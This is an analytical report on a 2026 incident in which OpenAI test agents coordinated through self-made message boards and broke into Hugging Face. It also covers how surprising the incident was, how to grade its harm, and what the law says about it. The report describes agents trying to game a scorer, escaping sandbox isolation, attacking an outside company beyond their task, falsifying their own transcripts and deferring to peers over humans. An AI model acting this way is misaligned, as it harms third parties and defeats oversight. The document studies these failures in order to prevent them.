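Nearly all of the 100 agents that the investigators sampled were after the scorer or the solutions. The investigators also tagged 66 agents as interested in credentials or equipment that all could share, and 44 as exploring an opportunity. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. These figures suggest that the attack spread mainly because agents saw an opening on the board that looked useful, and less because they received orders there. However, an agent may respond to pressure without mentioning it in its reasoning.

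Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment, and many agents recognised that it was not. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but treated the other agents' conduct as a reason to go on, writing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. One judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Another kept its stolen access but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and asked on the board for permission before sending anything. Another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the third agent obeyed. So agents could spread restraint through the board as well as methods, although they rarely did.

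A search of all the transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered telling a human, and none that did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, though they did not look for one. Others took their concerns to the board, which they treated as a reasonable authority. An agent that asks its peers for permission may look careful in its transcript even though it has consulted nobody responsible for it.

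Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks an important cause of this was subagent training, in which an agent learns to carry out work that another agent gives it. An agent trained this way could easily treat a stranger's request on a message board as a legitimate instruction. If that is most of the explanation, developers know roughly what to change. But that isn't certain, because instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 did something similar in AISI's July tests, using public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs.

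It is harder to say whether the board made its members behave worse. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the 90% rate applies mostly to agents that were already doing so. But only about a fifth of the board's members were working on Hugging Face before the breakthrough, so cheating on the test had not by itself led most of them to attack another company. News of a working method clearly changed what they did. To learn how much their peers' example added, researchers would have to give the same method to stuck agents working alone and see how many used it.

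Anderson also argues that groups of agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than their members do, because an agent with an ambitious goal needs more help and will try harder to recruit others. The events of July support this only weakly, because the agents' methods became much more ambitious but their goal remained a passing score on a test.

### How the board got in its own way

Agents on the board also failed to work together. In one case, an agent announced a risky step and said it would go ahead unless somebody objected. It waited about 40 seconds, got no reply, and proceeded. In another case, an agent had asked the others to leave its files alone and found that one of them had overwritten its work, so a job was about to run the wrong program. It suspected someone "reckless or malign", in the investigators' paraphrase.

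False information spread too. Several agents accidentally set off their own monitoring programs and apologised for the false alarms. Others thought they had found a pattern in when their environments restarted, and one persuaded other agents to bring their plans forward because of a predicted restart that never came. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action nobody wanted. Within hours agents had adopted digital signatures to prove who had written a message. At least 19 agents used the scheme, though one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

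At other times the rules worked. When the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared, a teammate looked up how long others had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and then restored the file from its own copy. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

Wijk and colleagues question how much this coordination helped. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and some of their projects may have been distractions. The AI agents that read the transcripts for the investigators may also have exaggerated how impressive and well organised the activity was.

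The board's largest effort was also aimed at a check that the scorer never made, and sharing had spread that error as efficiently as it spread the methods. The board barely helped its members pass the test, but they broke into another company in the process. Poor coordination is therefore a weak safeguard, because a group can fail at its goal and still harm others.

### The dispute over human terms

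At the end of August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a widely shared essay that retold these events as the story of three secret AI "civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) attributes the essay's appeal to how easy it is to understand, since agents that write to each other in English look very much like people talking.

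Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, called the essay "dangerously misleading". Seth objected to describing agents as giddy with excitement, as wanting or assuming things, and as dying, because in Seth's view they experience nothing and follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". Seth argues that this wording draws attention away from OpenAI's lax containment, may lead people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights on the basis that agents might die or suffer. Marcus (2026) reprints the core of the critique and endorses it in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*.

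Others thought it was hard to do without the human terms. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped with the research for Patel's essay, said so in Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026). Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, goes further, arguing that treating agents as human-like is the better way to predict what they will do. That view faces a difficulty because the same facts fit many human stories. Krishnan (2026), in *How to control an agent swarm*, lists several, including students in an exam, rebelling slaves and prisoners planning an escape. These stories would lead a reader to expect quite different behavior next, since a student goes home after passing the exam but a rebel keeps fighting.

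One way to test a claim about risk is to replace each human term with a description of behaviour and see how much of the claim is left. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar asks for a similar kind of account, in the style of an air-crash report. The table applies the test to four of the disputed terms.

| Human term | Behaviour it refers to | What is left of the claim about risk |
|---|---|---|
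| Giddy with excitement | Agents wrote exclamations on finding the board and began posting at once | New arrivals take up a shared channel quickly, whether or not they feel anything |
| Sacrifice | Agents ran experiments that could end their own runs, often after deciding that they would fail anyway | A group can carry out tests that no single agent could |
| Death | A run ended and its transcript stopped | Stopping one agent does not stop work that it has already posted |
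| Civilization | Agents exchanged methods, divided up work and set rules | Separate test runs can turn into one large project without anyone planning it |

The claims that matter most for safety still hold when stated in plain language. OpenAI's own summary is already plainly worded, and it is alarming enough: the models "communicated through unauthorized channels, exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure" and got into other organisations' systems. Axios reports that the MIT economist Christian Catalini objected to Patel's account because he thinks it hides the real cause, training that rewards high scores. He may well be right about the cause, but a break-in does the same damage whether the agent acted because training rewarded passing scores or because it held a grudge.

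The agents' behaviour doesn't show that they suffered. It also doesn't show a loyalty to each other that would hold in other circumstances, since many volunteers thought they had nothing to lose and some backed out when they had something to lose. Semafor takes from the metaphor the worry that agents who build a civilization will go on to conquer, but that idea comes from the history of Rome and Macedonia, and nothing in the transcripts supports it.

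Words like "believed" and "wanted" are harder to give up. Hundreds of agents could produce a correct flag that the scorer would have accepted, but they held it back. The short explanation is that they believed the scorer would check where the flag came from. A behavioural version is that they kept writing that the scorer would check, and acted in ways that would make sense if it did. This is longer but makes the same prediction, and neither version requires an agent to feel anything. The comparison with water on a slope would not have led anyone to expect the agents to hold back the flag. Seth's case is stronger for feelings and death than for beliefs and goals, provided that "beliefs" and "goals" refer only to patterns in what an agent writes and does.

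In one respect, the plain description is more worrying than Patel's. Patel's image of a civilization rising again from its predecessor's ashes suggests that survivors remember the old one, and that it could not return without them. On 6 July, while repairing Artifactory, OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the messages earlier agents had left there. Two days later, new agents that had never seen those messages were writing to each other again. Training may have given them the habit, since OpenAI's models had been improvising message boards since May. Either way, they didn't need to remember the old board to build a new one, so erasing a board does little to prevent the next.

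## What it means for an incident to be surprising

OpenAI's agents had been improvising message boards since May, so an employee who knew this should have been less surprised by the board of 8 July than one who did not. How improbable an event was beforehand depends on what the observer knew and how the event is described, so people can agree on every fact about the Hugging Face incident and still disagree about how surprising it was.

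### Surprisal

Surprisal is information theory's measure of surprise. If an observer gave an event the probability *p* beforehand, its surprisal is −log₂ *p* bits. An event the observer thought certain has a surprisal of 0, and each halving of the probability adds one bit, so an event given a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.

Suppose two OpenAI employees had estimated on 7 July how likely agents were to set up a message board that week. The first knew about the earlier boards and put the probability at 1/2, while the second had never heard of them and put it at 1/64. When the board appeared, its surprisal would have been 1 bit for the first employee and 6 bits for the second.

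These numbers are invented, but OpenAI did have people in both positions. According to OpenAI's technical report, around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert found agents in an ExploitGym evaluation using Artifactory as a message board. In early July, the leaders responsible for handling such incidents still did not realise that the board existed or that the communication mattered.

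Outsiders' expectations also depended on what they assumed about OpenAI. Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who wrote the day after OpenAI's disclosure: "This is only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes."

### One event, many descriptions

How surprising an event seems can depend on how much detail its description includes, because a more detailed description can never be more probable than a less detailed one. The same event can be described as "an agent cheats when stuck" or as "seven hundred agents attack Hugging Face." Published experiments had made the first close to certain by July 2026, but almost anyone would have thought the second very unlikely.

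The description of an incident also includes the time allowed for it to happen. In October 2024, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, gave a 95% chance that an AI system would be reported to have independently gained unauthorised access to another computer system before 2033. In December, they gave a 5% chance to the same kind of event before 2025, on the question *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024). The surprisal of such a report would have been 0.07 bits on the first question and 4.3 bits on the second.

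Any incident is surprising if it is described in enough detail. Nobody could have predicted that 53 agents would post exactly 1,188 messages in three hours, and it doesn't matter that nobody did. The details worth including are those that would have changed what somebody did if they had known them beforehand. Knowing the victim's name probably wouldn't have changed what OpenAI did, but knowing that agents in separate sandboxes could cooperate would have, because OpenAI had designed the test on the assumption that each would work alone.

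### Capability, propensity, form and scale

The July incident had at least four parts that an observer might or might not have expected: what the agents were able to do, what they tended to do, the form their coordination took, and its scale. The probability of all four together is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the surprisals add. The table gives made-up probabilities for one observer in June 2026.

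| Part of the incident | Probability, given the rows above | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: agents are able to break into a well-defended company | 9/10 | 0.15 bits |
| Propensity: some do so, unasked, in order to pass a test | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Form: separate agents work together through a channel they made themselves | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Scale: hundreds of them join in | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| All four | about 1/284 | 8.15 bits |

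This observer could truthfully say both that the agents' hacking skill was no surprise and that the incident was a very great one.

The evidence available before July was strongest on capability. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (22 July 2026) cites five sets of tests. In one, AISI found that both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company network, a task it estimated would take human experts several working days. In another, the security firm Irregular found that Sol had discovered several previously unknown flaws in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices.

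How surprising the incident was depends partly on when a forecaster made their prediction. Epoch AI's index of hacking ability shows Sol and Anthropic's Mythos far above the earlier trend, so someone extrapolating from older models would have expected less. Ptacek thinks that even a freely downloadable model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have escaped a sandbox like this one and hacked into most networks. Epoch AI says that downloadable models still lacked this level of skill in July 2026. The two claims partly describe different things, since breaking into "most networks" may require only known weaknesses, while the July attack used at least three previously unknown flaws.

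The evidence on propensity was more mixed. Experiments had shown agents cheating on impossible tasks, but few had gone as far as attacking an outside organisation. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), OpenAI said on 20 July that earlier models had met the same sandbox obstacle and given up. A forecaster who relied on those models would have set the probability too low. Nobody had yet found some of the other relevant evidence. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and discovered that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, in one case as early as April.

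Some features of the coordination had precedents in the AI Village, a public project that gives 27 agents, running on different models, a shared chat and long-term goals. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* reports that its agents had already appointed themselves leaders, divided up work and written guides for future agents. Some had helped one another while competing to sell the most merchandise. But they had not resorted to desperate measures on impossible tasks, and the project's researchers had not seen them abandon a stated goal to serve the group. Because the agents were allowed to talk, the project couldn't show whether isolated agents would build a secret channel.

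The incident's scale had the least precedent. OpenAI calls the incident the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". But how improbable the scale seemed depended on what people knew. Most outsiders did not know that OpenAI was launching tens of thousands of agents with access to the same package store. Someone who knew this could have inferred that, if a few agents found a way to communicate, hundreds might.

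### What Epoch AI and Cotra each expected

Five weeks after Epoch AI's article, Cotra, one of the independent investigators, published an apparently opposite reaction. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five unexpected findings from the investigation.

| Cotra's view before the investigation | What the investigators found | Part of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| A few agents had escaped separately, or one had created helpers, or the test was meant for several agents | About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack | Scale |
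| Reports of "notes" were garbled, or agents sometimes came across each other's files | Agents used several message boards, one with over 70,000 messages and files | Form |
| The agents wanted the answers to their tasks | Most wanted to learn how to fool the scorer | Propensity |
| No earlier view given | Agents risked their own results to help the group | Propensity and form |
| Agents had not yet made sophisticated attempts to cover up misbehaviour | Agents put great effort into falsifying their own transcripts | Propensity |

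The ability to hack into a company is not on the list. Epoch AI wrote that the exact details would have been hard to predict, and it treated the model's choice to attack as a separate and very important matter. When its article came out, the public knew that two models had been involved but did not know about the 700 agents. The claims mostly concern different parts of the incident, so they conflict much less than they appear to.

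Epoch AI and Cotra also start from different dates. Epoch AI asked what the test results had implied before the attack. Cotra's expectations date from late July, after OpenAI had announced the break-in, which puts them in the lower rows of the first table, where the observer already knows that agents could break in and did. Cotra's surprise therefore shows that even a specialist who had read OpenAI's first account did not guess the form or scale of the attack.

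One disagreement may remain, because Cotra was also surprised by the severity of what the agents achieved, while Epoch AI argues that earlier tests implied models could carry out such an attack. Both could be right if a large group of agents can do things its members can't do alone, as Wijk and colleagues think was true of the board. Tests of individual agents would then have predicted a break-in but underestimated what hundreds of agents could do together. To settle this, someone would have to run the same models on the same targets, alone and in groups.

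### Why memory is poor evidence of foresight

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander was baffled by this reaction to "the world's most predictable thing", by which he meant that an AI would at some point go rogue and try to hack people. He admits in the same post that he guessed wrong on the narrower question of which unreleased model had taken part.

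People who sincerely call an event predictable afterwards may still be mistaken about what they would have said before. *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, reported three experiments on this error, now known as hindsight bias.

In the first, about 370 students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account came with four possible outcomes. One group heard nothing about which had occurred. Each of the other four heard that a different outcome was the true one, which was false for three of them. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, based on the account. In one sample, students who had heard no outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who had heard that the British won put it at 57.2%.

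In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, hearing that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled.

In the second experiment, 80 students learned an outcome but had to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome were 9.2 points too high on average. In the third, 94 students had to guess the answers of other students who did not know what had happened, and the guessers who had learned an outcome overestimated by 8.7 points. People therefore overestimate what others could have foreseen by almost as much as they overestimate what they could have foreseen themselves.

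Fischhoff also describes a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to recall their predictions. If they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

Later replications of the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. One study with 890 participants repeated the second experiment and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which is fairly large. The other two, which also looked at depressive symptoms, did not find the effect. Hindsight bias is a good reason to distrust memories of foresight, but its size in any particular case is uncertain.

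The effect is also too small to explain everything people said about July. If it doubles the odds, the observer in the first table would remember giving the whole incident about 1 chance in 142 instead of 1 in 284. Even the largest ratio in Fischhoff's first experiment, 3.5, would raise the remembered chance to only about 1 in 82. Switching from the full description to "an AI tries to hack someone" changes the probability far more. So when one person calls the incident predictable and another calls it astonishing, the first thing to check is whether they mean the same thing by "the incident".

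Hindsight bias also makes admissions of surprise more credible than claims of foresight, because people tend to remember events as more expected than they were. Cotra might still have overstated the surprise to stress the danger, but hindsight bias usually leads people to understate it.

People should still take what happened into account when they think about the future. Fischhoff gives the example of a judge who has seen four nearly identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas then win the fifth war, the judge can reasonably raise the estimate of their chance of winning the next one, for instance from two in four to three in five. But the judge would be wrong to believe that the estimate had already been three in five before the fifth war.

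### What people had written down before July

A stricter test uses only predictions recorded before the event, and counts those that failed as well as those that came true. Several works had warned that agents might communicate or cooperate without permission. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, February 2025) treated collusion as one of three main ways in which groups of agents fail. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of AI risks that its compilers have since extended, defines collusion as undesired cooperation between agents and warns of "hidden communication channels" that arise without explicit training. This is close to what happened in July. By February 2026, *Colosseum* (2026) had proposed a way to audit groups of agents for collusion, and it cited earlier work on agents hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

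The same month, Clark (2026) wrote about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in *Import AI 443*. Clark hoped for technology that would stop people's agents from being "swayed by the alien conversations they will be having with their true peers". In July, an agent went ahead with the attack, which it knew was out of scope, partly because its peers were doing it. But Clark was writing about agents that people send out to talk to each other, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents apart.

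These warnings got the form of the danger largely right, but they are harder to judge as forecasts, because a warning that something can happen may be true even if it never does. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, makes a bolder claim in the title of its August article, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The institute can cite earlier work in support. In April and June 2025 it ran exercises about losing control of an AI, and in February 2026 Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly published *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which set out warning levels that rise as worrying behaviour moves from research settings into real-world systems. This work anticipated a broad kind of event, but the August article still lists the exact nature of the agents' collaboration among its open questions.

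Much older warnings show a similar pattern. *How prescient was the early AI safety community* (2026) reports Claude's assessments of several documents from before 2015. Claude judged that Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2006 paper on AI risk and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* were mostly right about the general nature of the problem but wrong about that of the technology. The writer had not checked these assessments. Claude also made them knowing how AI had developed by 2026, and Fischhoff's students went wrong when they likewise knew the outcome.

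Numerical forecasts are easier to check. The Metaculus question *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) opened in May 2025 and covered access to systems outside an AI's designated environment. The median forecast was 10 July 2028, almost exactly two years after the break-in. Forecasters gave a 25% chance that such access would happen before 30 January 2027, so an incident as early as July 2026 had a surprisal of at least 2 bits. Only 14 people took part, so this is weak evidence of what experts in general believed.

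Forecasters also seem to have erred in the other direction. In 2023, 43 people forecast on Metaculus when an agent like Auto-GPT would first be reported to have been used to do significant harm (*When will an agentized LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported*, 2023). Their median was May 2024, and they gave a 75% chance to a date before mid-January 2025. The question was still unresolved after May 2025, which suggests that they expected harm too soon, although the site may have been slow to rule on it.

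There is much better evidence that people foresaw the kind of event than that they foresaw its timing, and there is little sign that anyone publicly predicted its scale. Even people who expected trouble found the details hard to believe. Platformer quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz as saying that if the incident had been a story on LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed AI risk for years, it would have been "dismissed as too on the nose".

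### Foreseeable, foreseen and preventable

An incident's mechanics are foreseeable if known causes would lead an informed observer to expect events of that kind. In the July incident, the agents' capability and the cheating by stuck agents were foreseeable in this sense, and the unauthorised communication arguably was too. The incident was foreseen only if somebody actually expected it, and the best evidence of that is a dated record. Whether somebody should have prevented it is a separate question that depends on what the people in charge knew and what they could reasonably have done.

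Prevention doesn't require a detailed forecast. A company can cut off its test agents' internet access without knowing which website they would attack. And sometimes nobody can act on a forecast even if it is accurate, as when people outside OpenAI predicted that some developer's agents would eventually escape.

The strongest argument that OpenAI should have prevented the incident comes from its own records. The responders who found the message board on 27 June also saw that agents were using Artifactory to reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI took the system offline, removed the agents' shared credentials from new work and fixed the flaws it knew about, then resumed testing two days later. The agents still had access to a shared system,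 however, and still tended to search it for openings. After the July attack, OpenAI temporarily blocked all outbound network access from these research environments and removed Artifactory from them. It could presumably have done the same earlier, though this would have delayed its research.

Hindsight makes this case look stronger than it would have looked in June. Fischhoff's students changed their minds about both the probabilities and which facts mattered. Those who believed the British had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff traces the research to Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor, which described how people blamed the American naval commander for missing signals buried in noise. The 27 June alert is easy to pick out now. OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals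 could have prompted an earlier response, but it does not say how many similar alerts its staff were handling at the time.

The noise explains the 27 June decision better than the 7 July one. By 7 July, responders had found unauthorised accounts and other clear signs of a compromise, and no longer had to guess whether the alerts meant anything. The leaders in charge of the response did not know that agents were talking to each other, although other people at OpenAI already did.

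## Harm done, harm that was possible, and how each is graded

How surprising an incident was doesn't determine how bad it was. Fire brigades expect house fires, and some of those fires kill people. "How bad" can also mean several things.

Realised harm is the damage an incident did. Potential harm is the damage the same incident could credibly have done had it gone further. Expected harm is the sum of all the possible damages, each weighted by its probability. If outcome *i* has probability *pᵢ* and does damage *hᵢ*, then

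expected harm = *p₁h₁* + *p₂h₂* + … + *pₙhₙ*

Suppose an agent breaks into a software company. In this invented example, there is a 95% chance that the company only has to clean up, at a cost of $2 million. There is a 4.9% chance of a data theft costing $50 million, and a 0.1% chance that the agent sabotages software other companies depend on, costing $10 billion. The expected harm is 1.9 + 2.45 + 10, or about $14.4 million. That is about seven times the cost of the usual outcome, and most of it comes from the unlikely sabotage. If the true probability of sabotage is one in ten thousand, the expected harm falls to about $5.4 million.

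Expected harm also depends on when someone estimates it. On 7 July 2026, the Hugging Face break-in was only one of many possible events. By the morning of 12 July, agents had administrator-level access to some of the company's systems, so the expected harm was much higher, even though they had done little lasting damage.

### What the July incident did

OpenAI's technical report gives the fullest account of what the agents did. They ran their own code on 41 of the production servers that process Hugging Face's datasets and took full control of at least one underlying machine. They obtained administrator access to one cluster (a group of servers managed together) and created a program with high privileges in another. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging.

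Hugging Face's July figure of five customer datasets covers only customer content. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists what else the agents reached, including an internal database and a stored object containing 136 keys. Schneier quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer records the agents read were operational data about searches. Hugging Face found no bulk copying of its database and no unauthorised changes to its released software.

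OpenAI reports that a GPT-5.6 Sol agent copied a small number of rows from a private dataset into a public one, where anyone who found them could have read them.

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents also got into four accounts on four outside services. They took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal's own platform was not compromised. The agents stored stolen credentials and tools in another person's account at a storage service that OpenAI doesn't name.

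OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. It did have to clean up its research systems, where responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding a whole cluster. OpenAI stopped all training and use of HPIM on 25 July and delayed its main training runs.

Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and hired outside forensic specialists. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity. That is a small job for each user, but *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of developers on the platform at more than 18 million. If one in a hundred of them spent ten minutes on it, that would take 30,000 hours, or about fifteen years of work for one full-time employee. Nobody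 would notice most of this lost time, and an inventory of stolen files does not include it.

Nguyen and colleagues also list the official inquiries that followed, by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. These inquiries also cost money, but they resulted from how seriously people took the incident, so counting them as evidence of its seriousness would be circular.

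The actual harm was therefore greater than "five datasets" suggests, but still modest. No source reports an injury, a long service outage or a large theft of personal data.

### What the access would have allowed

The agents didn't fully use the access they had. The table lists four things they had obtained, what each could have led to, and what else would have had to happen first.

| What the agents had | What it could have led to | What was still missing |
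|---|---|---|
| Permission to change some of Hugging Face's source code, and a draft change in one private repository | Altered software reaching Hugging Face's users | Acceptance and release of the change, without anyone noticing |
| Credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and messaging | Theft of much more company or customer data | An attempt to take it, and success against the controls that were still working |
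| A file planted in OpenAI's package store under a trusted name | The agents' code running in other OpenAI test environments | A test environment that loaded the file |
| Administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and new public connections to some internal systems | An outside attacker getting into those systems | An attacker who found the connections and got past any remaining protection |

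The harm in the third row came closest to happening by itself. OpenAI says that if its infrastructure had created or restarted a particular kind of test target, the planted file could have been loaded and run automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

The case in the first row could have had the widest consequences, because many other companies build on what they download from Hugging Face. It also had the most steps left before that harm could occur. The agents got as far as a draft change and an automatic test run, and the draft never became part of a release.

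In the second row, some of Hugging Face's defences worked. Dubach reports that the company's controls refused 84 operations aimed at stores of credentials and cluster keys. The agents might have got round those controls with more time, but that is a guess, whereas they did have the 136 keys.

Whether the agents could have deleted or damaged the company's cloud systems is harder to assess. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that the agents had run every destructive cloud command as a simulation. A real command might have worked, or the system might have refused it.

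### How other fields grade events that hurt nobody

Nuclear power and aviation have few major accidents, so their regulators can't learn enough from actual harm alone. Both fields have formal ways to grade events that could have been much worse.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale runs from Level 1 to Level 7, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. The International Atomic Energy Agency grades events on three criteria: the effect on people and the environment, damage to radiation barriers and controls inside the facility, and the effect on "defence in depth", meaning the layers of protection that should prevent an accident even when one layer fails. An event's level is the highest it receives on any of the three.

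An event can therefore receive a high grade even if no radiation escaped. On the third criterion, Level 2 covers significant failures in safety provisions with no actual consequences, and Level 3 covers a near accident at a nuclear power plant with no safety provisions remaining. A fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain in 1989 disabled several safety systems, and the event received Level 3 even though it released no radiation. Weakened defences alone cannot take an event above Level 3, because Levels 4 to 7 require actual damage or a release.

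In aviation, Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation defines a serious incident as one with "circumstances indicating that there was a high probability of an accident". According to a note to the definition, accidents and serious incidents differ "only in the result". Countries must investigate accidents, as well as serious incidents involving aircraft above 2,250 kg.

British investigators gave this grade to a Boeing 737 that left Belfast in July 2017. The flight computer had an outside temperature of −52°C instead of the real temperature of about 16°C, so the engines were set to far too little power. The aircraft struck a light beyond the end of the runway and then climbed away. Nobody was hurt. The investigators concluded that the aircraft avoided a further collision only because the ground ahead was favourable and free of obstacles.

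The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes furthest by calculating how likely damage to the reactor core was, given what had already gone wrong. In its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, analysts start with a model of the plant that includes each safety system's failure rate. They mark whatever failed in the real event as failed, leave everything else at its usual rate, and calculate the chance that enough of the rest would have failed to damage the core.

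In a simplified, invented example, a plant loses its outside power and has two independent backup systems. One fails once in 100 uses and the other once in 50. Core damage requires both to fail, so its probability given the power loss is 1/100 × 1/50, or one in 5,000. If inspectors discover that the first backup was broken all along, the probability becomes one in 50. The realised harm is zero in both cases, but the second is a hundred times worse on this measure.

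The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls an event a precursor if the probability that it would lead to core damage is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if the probability is at least one in a thousand. For faults that go undetected for a while, it uses how much the fault raised the probability of core damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the coolant. The lining held, but the Commission estimated that the fault had raised the probability of core damage by about six in a thousand, which is six thousand times the threshold for a precursor.

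No official body grades AI incidents in any of these ways. If one did, OpenAI's side of the July incident would score poorly on defence in depth, because the sandbox and the network restrictions both failed and staff let the 27 June run continue after an alert. Hugging Face's side would score somewhat better, because some of its controls blocked the agents and its own staff detected and ended the intrusion.

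### What the law counts as an AI incident

AI laws mostly start from harm that has already occurred. The table gives the main definitions, including a non-binding one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

| Source | Term | What must have happened | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | Serious incident | A death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" for the most capable general-purpose models |
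| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, that causes death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; or certain kinds of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Critical safety incident | Closely follows California's definition | 72 hours |
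| OECD, 2024 | AI incident | Harm to health, rights, property, communities or the environment, or disruption of critical infrastructure | None |
| OECD, 2024 | AI hazard | An event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" | None |

The July incident killed nobody and did not irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure, but under the EU AI Act it may qualify as serious harm to property, or as a breach of fundamental rights if the agents took personal data. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A voluntary code of practice under the Act, which OpenAI has signed, supports a broad reading of the reporting requirement. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

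The European Commission's first draft of the Act, from 2021, defined a serious incident as one that "leads, might have led or might lead" to the listed harms. The final text keeps only "leads", so a near miss no longer counts.

Even an incident that did enough harm might fall outside the Act if the model involved had not been released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis in Chinese, argues that this is a gap in the law, because models may get out of control while still being tested. OpenAI never intended to release HPIM, which drove most of the attack, but Sol was already on sale. On a strict reading, the duty to report could therefore depend on the few agents that ran on Sol.

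OpenAI's reporting has been uneven. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that the Act may not have required. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

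The Commission can ask questions without settling that point. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient. According to the report, the office then sent both companies formal requests for information, one of which concerned the Hugging Face incident. Legal experts still disagree about whether the Act applies.

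California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models based on the computing power used to train them, whether or not they are released. But most of its definition of an incident depends on someone being hurt. OpenAI's loss of control of its agents in July counts only if it caused death or bodily injury. The July incident also fell far short of the law's threshold for a "catastrophic risk", which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

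Only one part of the definition can be met without actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It exempts deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exemption probably doesn't apply.

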